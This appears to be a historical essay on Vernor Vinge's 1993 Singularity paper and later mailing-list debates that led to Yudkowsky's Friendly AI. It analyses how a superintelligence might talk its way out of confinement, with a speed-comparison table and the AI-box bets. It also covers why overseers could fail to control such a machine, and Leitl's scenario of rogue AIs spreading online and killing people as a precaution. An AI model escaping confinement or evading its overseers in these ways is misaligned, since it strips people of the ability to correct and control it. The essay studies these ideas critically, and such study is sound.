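Vernor Vinge explained in *The Coming Technological Singularity* why he doubted that anyone could tell in advance how a superintelligence would behave. He also doubted that people could lock such a machine up, or bind it with rules, while they found out. He wrote the paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor in March 1993. Vinge described himself as a technological optimist, but he thought he would feel more comfortable if superintelligence were a thousand years away instead of twenty. Participants in the 2026 debate still disagreed about whether its behavior could be predicted.

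### Why he thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from intelligent computers, from large networks that "wake up" together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biology. He expected rapid change afterwards because of how much faster problem-solving had already become. People can test ideas in their heads, often thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them through the survival or death of animals. Machines would be faster still, and could use their speed to design better machines.

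Vinge allowed that superintelligence might never arrive. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak. Even that gap would close in about fifty years if computing power doubled every eighteen months. Vinge's pessimistic case therefore also requires the doubling to stop, which might happen if chips became too complicated for people to design.

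But if the Singularity could happen, Vinge was sure that it would. Even if every government were in "deadly fear" of it, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that banned such advances would only ensure that someone else got them first.

This doesn't follow if the fear is universal and justified. A government that expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, including its builders, gains nothing by building it first. Competition leads to the machine only if some builders expect to benefit from it or don't notice when they have gone too far. The second is quite plausible. A company that makes its programs 5 per cent better at writing software has done something profitable and apparently harmless, and so has the rival that improves on them by another 5 per cent. After 48 such steps the programs would be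 ten times as good, though no single step would have seemed like the place to stop. Vinge imagined the researchers protesting afterwards that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

### Why it would not be a tool

When I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people could trust the machine's answer only if it were already docile enough to answer honestly, in which case it would hardly need controlling.

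Vinge thought that Good had understood the runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge's comparison leaves out that engineers would build the machine, whereas rabbits did not build people. Others later argued that the machine's goals would come from its design. But the comparison does show that people could not expect to control a much more intelligent machine by outwitting it, so it would go on serving them only if it were willing to.

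### Locking it up

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened humanity's position. But he argued that people could still use such a machine safely by confining it physically or building rules into it, and by examining its results before acting on them.

Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut up in a house, with only limited information from outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, he thought, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set them free. A million-fold difference in speed works out as follows:

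| Time for the guards | Time for the machine |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 12 days |
| 95 seconds | 3 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | 57,000 years |

A guard who took ten seconds to read one sentence of the machine's advice would give it nearly four months to plan the next.

Vinge called this kind of mind, human in quality but very fast, "weak superhumanity", and thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. "Strong superhumanity" would mean a mind that was better as well as faster. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of this would produce any human insight. The prisoner in his example is only weakly superhuman, so his argument doesn't depend on assumptions about alien ways of thinking. If people couldn't confine that prisoner, they would have little chance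 of confining a strongly superhuman mind.

However, time to think can't replace information. A prisoner who has never seen the lock can't deduce its combination. The machine would also have to wait what felt like weeks to learn whether each trick had worked. Its keepers could restrict its output too. With ten yes-or-no answers it could choose among about a thousand possible messages, and with twenty among about a million. Twenty answers may be too few to manipulate anyone, but they are too few to describe a new medicine as well. To make the machine more useful, the keepers would have to allow longer answers, and the design of a medicine or a computer chip is long enough to hide something they don't understand.

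Vinge also assumed that the machine would want to leave, as a human prisoner would. He gave no argument for this, though the machine Clemmensen described in 1996, which wanted as much computing capacity as possible, would have a motive. Yudkowsky later made bets with members of SL4 over whether a confined AI could persuade a person to release it, and he won some of them.

### Rules that competitors would drop

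Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind, like Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Vinge replied that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous model.

If machines improve themselves, even a slight handicap compounds. Suppose an unrestricted machine doubles its ability every year, while a safer machine's rules limit it to nine doublings in ten years. After ten years the safer machine would be half as capable. With only five doublings, it would be one thirty-second as capable.

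But buyers don't always want the most powerful product. Few people would buy a car without brakes, and a company with a superhuman machine will want it to obey. Competition therefore gives much more support to rules that protect the owner than to rules that protect everyone else, such as a rule against ruining the owner's competitors.

The danger is greatest when the competitors are armies. In 1998 Vinge described two states, each convinced that whoever reached superintelligence first would win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours of the race both take enormous risks. He thought this might cause "a real extinction event". Either side might remove its machine's rules for fear that the other had already done so.

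Vinge gave up Asimov's idea with regret. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. He called such machines "benevolent gods", though he admitted that one of his own wishes might be to become one.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

Vinge thought that if nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity, its results could be "pretty bad", possibly including human extinction. He recalled Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might simply decide they no longer needed citizens.

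But he did not think extinction was necessarily the most frightening outcome. A superhuman civilisation would still have many jobs for minds of roughly human ability, such as running a device or handling a lower function of a larger mind. Some of these minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, but so devoted to one task that today they would be in a mental hospital. Perhaps none would be human by descent, but they might be the closest thing to humans left.

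Vinge introduced this possibility by asking readers to think about how people treat animals. He did not explain why it could be worse than extinction, but the reason is fairly clear. Unlike the dead, minds like these might suffer, and a superintelligence could make as many of them as it found useful. The possibility also counts against Moravec's view of succession, because a civilisation could inherit all of human science and still depend on such minds.

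### What Vinge hoped for

Vinge also described the best outcome he could imagine, in which people would become their own successors and their knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. Those who chose to stay as they were would receive "benign treatment", and might even appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. People could live as long as the universe allowed, and much of what they value, including "knowledge, memory, thought", need never be lost.

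Vinge thought that a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To live much longer, it would have to become far greater, and he wondered what fellow feeling it would then have for "the soul that it was originally". If a mind can grow too great to care about its former self, it may care even less about people who never changed.

Vinge ended by suggesting that the new era would be too different to judge in the usual terms of good and evil. He thought those terms assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly, whereas superhuman minds could copy parts of themselves, merge and divide. His argument may hold for relations among the superhumans, but people who stayed as they were would still be separate minds, and killing them would be as wrong as it is now.

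In 1996 Vinge wrote a more hopeful essay for a British science-fiction convention. He wrote that many people feared what would come because they reasoned from how humans treat animals. He suggested bacteria and business corporations as better models. Very different types of bacteria exchange genes, so a losing strain can still contribute to later solutions. When a company fails, its staff usually take their knowledge elsewhere. If superhuman minds competed like this, the losers would continue to take part.

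The two models differ in what they preserve. Employees normally survive a company's bankruptcy, while a bacterium's genes can survive in other bacteria after it dies. A superintelligence that preserved all human knowledge but no humans would still fit the bacterial model.

### Good's Meta-Golden Rule

The essay's most direct reason to hope for kindness was the Meta-Golden Rule, which Vinge attributed to Good and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge clearly remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had written it down, so he asked readers for help.

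Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and reported that most of his friends did not believe in it because the payoff was so hard to state. People who follow the ordinary golden rule often benefit because those they treat well can return the favour, but an inferior may have nothing to offer in return.

A machine might still follow the rule if it expected to meet something greater than itself, such as a later machine or a visitor from another star. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a stronger mind will one day treat it as it treated humans. By Yudkowsky's calculation, leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. A one-in-a-million chance of losing everything is an expected loss over a thousand times larger, so the machine would do better to spare people.

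But the calculation works only if the stronger mind is more likely to reward mercy than to punish it, and it might equally despise the weaker machine for wasting sunlight. The weaker machine has no reason to follow Good's rule unless there is some reason to expect the stronger mind to follow it.

Vinge himself made the more modest claim that if people managed to follow the rule, this might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is "in this universe". Humans who treat animals well with nothing to gain show that a powerful mind can be kind, but their sympathies evolved, so they are weaker evidence of what a machine would do.

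*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the slightly different version that Vinge published in Whole Earth Review that winter, omits Good's rule and the passage on benevolent gods. Readers who knew only this version would have found most of Vinge's fears but fewer of his reasons for hope.

### Why enhanced humans might be no safer

Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building a superhuman machine, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested entering teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, improving how groups work together online, and connecting electronics to nerves. He also proposed experiments on animal embryos, so that a brain could develop with the connections already in place.

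Vinge had hoped that these methods of enhancing human intelligence would be clearly safer, since people would take part in the change. Kurzweil later based his merger argument on a similar hope. But after reviewing the methods, Vinge was sure only that they deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge wrote that even an Internet that woke up along with all of humanity could be a nightmare.

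His main reason was that millions of years of evolution had led people to treat competition as deadly. He thought much of this instinct was no longer necessary in a world where losers could copy the winners and join their enterprises. An enhanced human would still have it, so a machine built from scratch "might possibly be a much more benign entity".

This resembles Yudkowsky's argument of 1996, but Vinge offered it only as a possibility. It has the same gap, since such a machine would also lack inherited sympathy. People choosing between enhancing humans and building machines would know something about only the first risk. Humans range from saints to murderers, but people could at least choose whom to enhance. Nobody in 1993 had any experience of what goals machines built from scratch would have.

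By 2008 Vinge was somewhat less worried about enhanced elites. In an interview with Orban, published posthumously in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he said that people who became more intelligent along with their machines would probably be more benign than most elites of the past. He still found it unsettling that they might move away from everyone else.

### The discussion of 1998

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) wrote that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, including Bostrom, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the novelist David Brin. Good, Drexler, Moravec and Minsky were also invited but did not contribute. Vinge answered each comment, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians list. Brin,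 Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished the discussion under the same title in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence would plausibly arrive if progress continued for a few more years, and that it would lead to kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He told Brin that this did not rule out the destruction of humanity as a side effect.

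Vinge was also wary of his own enthusiasm. In his comment, Yudkowsky had presented the Singularity as both good and inevitable, and Vinge felt strongly drawn to agree. But he observed that many of the most persuasive ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

On 15 September he ranked the possible outcomes from most to least likely, while calling it "really foolish" to bet:

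1. A very hard takeoff, in which superintelligence develops extremely quickly, spread across many small connected processors.
2. No Singularity, because people never learn to manage very complex software.
3. Intelligence amplification. He thought "Metaman" was equally likely. This was the biophysicist Gregory Stock's idea that humanity and its machines are becoming a single global organism, and Vinge expected it to develop gently.

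Vinge hoped for a slow transition, which he called "ever so much safer", but he put the fastest one first. The fastest transition would also produce the superintelligence that was hardest to confine. Drexler's guards could watch a machine in a laboratory, but there would be no single place to lock up a superintelligence spread across a worldwide network.

Vinge suggested a way to tell early whether his second outcome was coming true. He speculated that the usefulness of software might increase only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that a millionfold increase in power would add only six times as much usefulness as a tenfold increase. He did not claim that this was a real law, but he would bet on something like it if engineers continued to design software step by step. If they turned to unpredictable methods resembling biology, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and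 in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms.

Vinge was right about the timing. AI researchers turned to neural networks in large numbers from about 2012. This shift also strengthens his doubts about built-in rules and undermines the laws that Moravec wanted to write into robot companies.

### Can people understand posthumans at all?

The liveliest dispute was over Vinge's comparison of people facing a superintelligence to goldfish, which have no idea what humans are doing. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans can and also have sciences of the mind to help them. He thought the future would get gradually harder to predict, as it always does, with no sharp point beyond which nothing could be foreseen. Damien Sullivan likewise thought that an open-minded person with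 enough time could follow any of a superintelligence's ideas, though some might be too large for one human memory.

In July 1998 one subscriber who believed that people could understand superintelligent minds conceded that the details might be obsolete by the time they did. He compared this to using an old computer chip to break codes that a much newer chip changed every day. People who understand a machine's plan only after the machine has carried it out can't use that knowledge to protect themselves.

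Finney took the comparison with insects more literally. Butterflies don't understand people, but they avoid large animals, which is usually the right thing to do when a person approaches. Lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. People might similarly predict a few simple things about posthumans that matter to them, even if they couldn't understand most of the posthumans' thoughts.

But insects acquired these habits over many generations, as those without them died. The habits also didn't protect them from insecticides, which were unlike anything in their past. Humanity would be meeting a superintelligence for the first time, and might not get another chance.

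Hanson had offered a mathematical forecast of how competing colonists would spread through space. Clemmensen admired the reasoning but questioned the assumptions that superintelligences would want to expand and that there would be more than one of them. He suggested they might instead conclude that they all had reason to merge. Clemmensen had presented the machine he described in 1996 only as a possibility, which requires less knowledge than a forecast.

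Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" kept intelligent people from thinking about the future. Sandberg had said that the word ended inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" did. Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it this way. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view and found it increasingly plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good intuition. He added that speculating about such minds was fun and, if the transition was slow, "a matter of life and death".

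In a post of 7 September in *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) accepted this milder claim but questioned its timing. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that humanity's descendants might be hard to imagine in a billion years, whereas Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines. To Hanson, Vinge seemed to be assuming that progress speeds up with the processors doing the thinking. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated for most of the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth. Finney replied that computers still did only a small part of the world's thinking. This did not satisfy Hanson, who eventually concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would follow the arrival of superhumans.

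Another subscriber, Michael Lorrey, argued that the Singularity would always stay in the future, like a horizon, because people's understanding would grow as they approached it. Moravec had told Vinge much the same in 1982, saying "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge answered Lorrey that a horizon implies a traveller who remains the same person. He thought it would be misleading to call a child an embryo that had merely travelled further. Unenhanced people, moreover, would not be on Moravec's curve.

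### Does unpredictability support fear or hope?

Mitchell Porter, an Australian transhumanist, ended his part in the discussion by saying that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin. He said he could now confirm that superintelligences would be incomprehensible and would not uplift humans, but that whether they would leave people alone "remains uncertain".

Ignorance alone doesn't give a probability, because people with the same knowledge can get different answers by dividing up the possibilities differently. Someone who divides the future into "people survive" and "people die", and treats the two as equally likely, gets a 50 per cent chance of death. Yudkowsky thought people would die only if superintelligences needed atoms and did not value humans. Each condition may or may not hold, which gives four combinations, and someone who treats all four as equally likely gets a 25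 per cent chance of death.

A better argument for fear is that a machine pursuing some unknown project might upset the conditions people need to live, such as a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and land for crops. Suppose people depend on ten such conditions, and the machine has a 10 per cent chance of upsetting each one. If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten survive is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). But this assumes that the machine is indifferent to people, since a machine that cared about them would preserve all ten.

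It also assumes that the machine operates where people live. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who took part in the discussion, pointed out that humans and bacteria share the Earth without competing for everything. Vinge agreed that superintelligences might prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. He added that "second and third rate superhumans" might unfortunately still be stuck in humanity's part of the universe.

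Nielsen also argued that a prediction does not have to be certain to be useful, and that the laws of physics would limit even a superintelligence. But predicting what a mind will do requires knowing its goals as well as its abilities. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't foresee the moves, but he can confidently predict that he will lose, because he knows that the grandmaster wants to win. If the grandmaster were secretly trying to lose, the same skill would produce the opposite result. Vinge's argument about confinement predicts what a superintelligence could do, but whether people should fear it depends on what it would want, which the argument doesn't establish.

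Unpredictability therefore weakens promises of safety more than it weakens warnings. The arguments from wisdom, inheritance, merger and trade all depend on knowing something about how superhuman minds will behave. If nobody can know this, those arguments fail, and so do predictions of certain extinction. But a person who recommends caution needs to show only that a disaster is reasonably possible.

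Bostrom objected in 1998 that if people could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they would have no reason to prefer one way of bringing it about to another. He thought they could know a good deal, because they could influence the values of the minds they created.

In 1993 Vinge compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which a small push can start. He wrote that people were free to choose the initial conditions, though it might not be clear which push was the right one. By 2008 he advised drawing on the knowledge of as many people as possible, and he thought the Internet, with its hundreds of millions of users, was the best way to do so. But he still thought the whole transition could take about a hundred hours, which would leave very little time to consult them.

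## How Yudkowsky and the lists turned to Friendly AI, 2000–2001

In December 1998 Bostrom urged designers to give the first superintelligence strong moral drives, and Yudkowsky answered that this was more dangerous than letting the machine find its own. By September 2000 Yudkowsky was telling the Extropians list that a superintelligence would be friendly to humans if its programmers gave it that goal. He had just founded an institute to build one. For a while he held both views. His 2004 and 2008 accounts of his change of view differ in places from what he wrote at the time.

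### An institute to build a superintelligence

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur who provided its first money. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the institute's present name) dates the founding to 27 July 2000. The SL4 mailing list had been running since 6 February. A member of both lists recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from the Extropians list so that people could talk coherently about the most shocking ideas. Yudkowsky still argued on the Extropians list, where subscribers questioned him about the institute.

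Vita-More asked whether the Singularity Institute would study the coming Singularity and find ways to handle the growth of machine intelligence, or "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied, in a message that Brian Atkins quoted on 3 September. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that the founders knew this was significantly more promising than any other course of action, and that time was valuable.

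Yudkowsky had wanted to build a superintelligence for years, but his method had changed. *SITE*, posted on New Year's Day 2000, announced a plan to start an AI industry through open-source development, with 2010 as the target date for the Singularity. After founding the institute, he added a note saying that much of the plan was obsolete, that the industry might be unnecessary, and that the institute did not currently intend to work in the open. The institute would develop a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and improve itself until it surpassed humans. Later, in September 2000, Yudkowsky predicted that the project would cost less than a typical large corporation had spent on preparing its computers for the year 2000.

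According to the timeline, the institute's tax returns stated its purpose from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This wording is better evidence of what the founders wanted in 2001 than of what they wanted in July 2000, because American charities file these returns after the end of the year they cover, and the institute gained tax-exempt status only in April 2001.

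### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

The main argument of September 2000 began with messages congratulating Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins on the institute. A subscriber called Zero Powers said he understood why people would want an AI to be friendly, but not why the AI would want to be. He didn't expect it to be malignant like the Blight, the murderous superintelligence in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. But he thought that if he were that intelligent, he would resent being asked to solve people's "puny, little problems" when he could be exploring the universe.

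On 5 September another subscriber, xgl, replied that an engineered mind would have had no parents, siblings or competitors, and so would feel nothing like gratitude. Summarising Yudkowsky's earlier writings, xgl added that such a mind, if it acted at all, would do so because the action was objectively right. xgl found little comfort in this and would approach even the best available superintelligence "with fear and trembling".

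Yudkowsky joined in three hours later. He said Powers had described how an evolved human would feel, since evolution had equipped people to detect cheats and avoid exploitation. He then gave a reason for friendliness that did not depend on moral truth. All supergoals, his term for goals that a mind pursues for their own sake, might be arbitrary, which he wrote "seems to be the default scenario". If so, the machine should do what people asked "for lack of anything better to do".

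In 1998 Yudkowsky had expected rational goals to win in any sufficiently intelligent mind. He now treated having no such goals as the default. But his new argument has a gap, because a mind with no goals has no more reason to grant a request than to ignore it. Even with nothing better to do, it would stay idle unless somebody had built it to act on requests.

Finney raised this difficulty about an hour and a half after Yudkowsky's message. He wrote that an AI would begin as a programmer's tool, then become as clever as an ordinary person, then as clever as a genius, and then superintelligent. Its makers would have to direct it in the early stages, because it could not choose its own goals any more than existing programs could. He did not see how they could later remove the structures that told it how to spend its time without leaving it "spinning its wheels". Choosing requires some way to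 rank the options, and a ranking already implies goals. He compared a mind that chose its own goals to someone proving his own axioms.

Finney's objection also applies to the hope that a machine would discover morality by itself. A program that searches for the right goals needs a test for recognising them, and its programmers have to write that test.

Emlyn O'Regan, by contrast, thought the machine must have a drive of its own. He argued that something keeps people seeking enlightenment, and that without a similar desire a seed AI would never improve itself into a superintelligence. Once superintelligent, it would find human requests banal or idiotic. Powers likewise thought it would be impossible to build a superintelligence without curiosity. Yudkowsky answered Powers that a machine could seek knowledge in order to grant human wishes better. It would need only goals and the ability to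 model reality, not a feeling of pleasure at the sight of a new solar system.

This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence requires curiosity for its own sake. It also shows why it matters which goal comes first. A machine has a reason to stop an experiment that would kill people if it studies the world to help them, but not if it values knowledge above everything else.

### Lorrey's markets and overseers

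Michael Lorrey expected incentives to make the machine helpful. He wrote that an AI built by humans would soon realize that it owed its existence to them and needed their help to become independent. It would learn how markets work and solve people's problems in return for more processing power and autonomy. He considered a psychopathic mind a malfunctioning one, and thought that "proper oversight systems" should quickly put down any psychopathic superintelligence. He assumed that the institute would make such controls a main area of research.

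Yudkowsky replied within the hour that Lorrey had assumed the machine would want independence without explaining how that desire would get into it. He also thought that people could not oversee an AI more intelligent than themselves, or put down a superintelligence "like some kind of wounded pet", so they had to make such decisions before the seed AI became superintelligent.

Under Lorrey's trade, the machine helps people in order to win autonomy, so it would also lose that reason to help them once it was autonomous. His comparison with psychopaths is misleading, because a machine without sympathy would be malfunctioning only if somebody had built sympathy in.

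Yudkowsky rejected even the word "control". A slavemaster controls someone whose desires conflict with his own, he argued, but a well-designed AI would have no conflicting desires to suppress. He had feared since 1996 that a machine would revolt against values its makers had locked in, and he still opposed locking them in. But he now thought programmers could give it good values without doing so, as long as they were honest with it and used only reasoning they would accept themselves. He told Lorrey that only someone who was the AI's friend could build a friendly one.

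That last claim is doubtful. Hostility might lead an engineer to add restraints that do more harm than good, but his feelings about the machine don't determine whether he gives it the right goal.

Yudkowsky also wrote that the builder must get this right the first time, and that the AI, being a friend, could then recover from any mistakes its programmers had made. Both claims can hold if the programmers' mistakes don't affect whatever makes the AI want to correct mistakes. But if they are wrong about what friendship means, the AI may not recognize the error.

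### Leitl's objection from evolution

Eugene Leitl doubted that anyone could build a lasting goal into a superintelligence. On 6 September he responded to the suggestion that the machine would do what people asked by writing, "Sorry, I don't believe in Santa Claus." Yudkowsky's proposal assumed a single machine, which Leitl considered "brittle as hell". He saw no way for the world to reach or stay in that state, and wrote that if it did, all of evolutionary biology would "go out of the window".

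He did not spell out the argument from evolution, but it is easy to reconstruct. If many AIs copy themselves, and a friendly one uses 1 per cent of its resources to help people, it produces 99 copies for every 100 that an indifferent rival produces. If the two types start in equal numbers, the friendly AIs make up about 27 per cent of the population after a hundred generations and less than 1 per cent after five hundred. Copying a program may take only minutes, so friendly AIs could soon be outnumbered even if they used only a very small share of their resources to help people.

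The calculation holds only if indifferent AIs exist and nobody stops them from multiplying. A single superintelligence that checked every copy of itself for errors and prevented rivals from arising would not face this selection. Leitl thought it was impossible to sustain such a machine, but Yudkowsky's plan depended on it. As in Hanson and Bostrom's 1996 debate, the answer depends on whether there would be one dominant AI or many.

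Leitl also objected to Yudkowsky's remark that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not make mistakes. He argued that no machine could hold a complete description of both itself and the world around it, since it is part of that world. He was right that such a machine could not be infallible. But Yudkowsky had added that an AI not clever enough to avoid mistakes should realise this and help its makers add safeguards against mistakes that would interfere with its goals. This assumes that the AI already has the right goals, because the same safeguards would protect a bad goal just as well.

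Another subscriber, Barbara Lamar, had noticed a related problem. She could not reconcile that remark with the idea that the machine would obey for lack of anything better to do. She did not see how a machine with no preferences could have goals of its own.

By the end of the month Leitl had described his fear that rogue AIs would spread through the global network and improve rapidly by competing with one another and with the people trying to shut them down. While they were still vulnerable to attack, he thought, they would probably kill everyone as a precaution, and he said he would do the same in their place. A subscriber had suggested that people with machine implants could watch for such programs, but Leitl thought the biological parts of their brains would make them too slow.

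Samantha Atkins, who quoted this scenario on 28 September, replied that the AIs would soon become impossible to kill and would then have no need to kill anyone, and that they would lack human experience of running real societies. She asked why they shouldn't develop compassion for another intelligent species, and whether Leitl believed that logic ruled it out. But in Leitl's scenario the AIs kill while they are still vulnerable, so becoming safe later wouldn't prevent the killing. Nor would they develop compassion merely because logic allows it.

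### The answer of 7 September

On 7 September Jon Reeves asked why an AI would want to be unfriendly. He said that exterminating several billion people would take a lot of time and energy, and that most intelligent beings seemed to value diversity. Yudkowsky agreed that the AI would have no motive to be hostile, but warned that it might see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and use people for "spare parts".

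Yudkowsky then asked why "an arbitrary piece of source code" would start to value diversity. If Reeves answered that diversity makes the universe a better place, he would have to explain how the goal of making the universe better got into the code. Yudkowsky applied the same test to friendliness, and answered that an AI might have the supergoal of being friendly to humans because "the programming team put it there."

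In 1996 he had expected the machine to work out its goals for itself, and Lorrey wanted to give it incentives and overseers. In the answer to Reeves, good behaviour starts with the programmers:

| | Why the machine treats people well | What would defeat this |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral discovery** | It works out what is right and does it | There is no moral truth, the machine ignores it, or it does not favour people |
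| **Trade and force** | It gains by helping, and overseers destroy it if it turns on people | It stops needing people and can outwit the overseers |
| **Design** | Its programmers gave it the goal of being friendly | They describe the goal badly, or the goal later changes |

A programmer who chooses a machine's supergoal doesn't have to predict or supervise everything it does. Jason Joel Thompson asked whether a superior intelligence would find a way round anything that limited it. Yudkowsky replied that Thompson was confusing supergoals with subgoals, the steps a mind takes towards its supergoals. Programmers could tell a very intelligent AI what to achieve, but not how. Similarly, a taxi passenger chooses the destination and the driver chooses the route. A better driver knows more ways round a traffic jam, but this gives him no reason to change the destination.

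The idea was new to Yudkowsky but had already appeared on the list. Finney had written two days earlier that goals had "to be designed in", and More and Bostrom had given similar advice in 1996 and 1998.

Yudkowsky still thought an AI might discover an objective morality. On 6 September he told Powers what an AI with a friendly supergoal would do if it began to ask existential questions. If there was no objective morality, the questions would have no answers, and the AI would keep the goals its programmers had suggested. If there was one, those suggestions "will get junked anyway". The programmers would have admitted from the start that their suggestions lacked an ultimate justification, so he thought the AI should not discard them for that reason alone, but should wait until it had found something superior.

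In Yudkowsky's 1998 wager, the possibility that nothing really mattered had no effect on the calculation. He now had a plan for that case. But the plan protected people only if there was no objective morality, or if objective morality happened to favour them. Otherwise, the machine would abandon its goal of being friendly. Earlier that year, he had still been willing to accept human extinction if superintelligences judged it right.

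On 8 September, after another subscriber's correction, xgl revised the summary of Yudkowsky's view to say that the machine would act because something was objectively right or because it had nothing better to do. Yudkowsky's design might have allowed for the second possibility from the beginning, xgl wrote, but xgl had not seen this confirmed before.

If a machine's goals come from its programmers, other people have a reason to care who the programmers are. Samantha Atkins warned Yudkowsky that he needed people to understand the project well enough not to lynch him or shut it down. He answered on 24 September that he needed only "a finite and rather small number" of people. By then he was complaining that, after weeks of discussion, nobody was bothering to distinguish subgoals from supergoals.

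### From the thread to *Creating Friendly AI*

That autumn Yudkowsky gave a talk on friendly AI at a Foresight Institute gathering, with Minsky in the audience. Minsky worried that an AI asked to prove the Goldbach conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers, might wipe everyone out in the process. On 24 October Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that Minsky had not got very far in his thinking, because in this example a subgoal overrides a supergoal.

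Yudkowsky was right about an AI whose supergoal is to be friendly. It would prove theorems only to help people, so killing them would defeat the purpose. But a careless programmer could make proving a conjecture the supergoal, and the AI would then have no reason to avoid killing anyone who got in its way. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to build in friendliness to prevent the kind of outcome Minsky described.

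The same day Brian Atkins explained that when Yudkowsky spoke of the Singularity, he meant a friendly one. Atkins credited discussions like those on the list with making at least some AI researchers aware of the issue. In November a subscriber, Spike Jones, pointed out that advocates of nanotechnology always described safeguards when they spoke in public. He asked what the institute's equivalent was, and whether the machine would have an off switch. Like Lorrey, Jones still thought of safety as something to add to the machine.

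In April 2001 the Singularity Institute became a tax-exempt charity. In its announcement, which the Foresight Institute published as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, it described its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the first AI to surpass humans. It was also beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects. Friendliness was now part of its public programme, but it still meant to build the AI itself. In a much later statement, the institute called itself an organisation "dedicated to researching artificial intelligence risks", which would not have fitted the project Yudkowsky described to Vita-More.

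Yudkowsky released version 0.9 of *Creating Friendly AI* on 18 April 2001 and version 1.0 on 15 June. In the abstract of version 1.0, he asked whether a human-equivalent or superhuman mind would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". In November 1996 he had thought he knew the answer, but now he offered a design intended to make such a mind benevolent, and an analysis of how AI psychology was likely to differ from human psychology.

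### What Yudkowsky said later

In an SL4 post of 29 December 2004, Yudkowsky first looked back on what he now called his mistake. The post was about an essay on winning over investors in AI, and in it he warned the essay's author that the questions people keep asking can distort one's thinking. He asked himself whether he would have been so wrong about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" if people on the Extropians list hadn't bothered him about it, and decided that he would have been. He put more blame on those who had told him earlier that intelligence has nothing to do with goodness.

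In 2008 he told the same story in an autobiographical essay. When someone asked how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, he had taken the question for denial. His ethics seemed to him a product of his intelligence, and he thought nobody could explain a problem in the theory of cooperation to a chimpanzee. The two accounts agree, but he wrote both from memory, so the second doesn't confirm the first.

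The 2004 post also shows how far his views had moved since 2001. Asked, in effect, what AI was likely to do, he answered, "Turn the solar system into paperclips." He had once said that nobody could predict a superhuman intelligence, but intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him then. Now he would start a Friendly AI only after making a very strong prediction about its effects. He missed the days when he thought he could throw promising algorithms at the problem, and he now considered Friendly AI harder to build than a dangerous self-improving machine.

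*That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) describes how Yudkowsky came to want a fallback. In 2000 he still thought that, given his wager, nobody had a justified reason to oppose building a superintelligence. Then he realised that some people might prefer not to be killed even if life was meaningless. His first reply was that if nothing was right, respecting their preferences wasn't right either. But those people would then have a reason to back a rival project, and the conflict could hinder the work if life did have a meaning.

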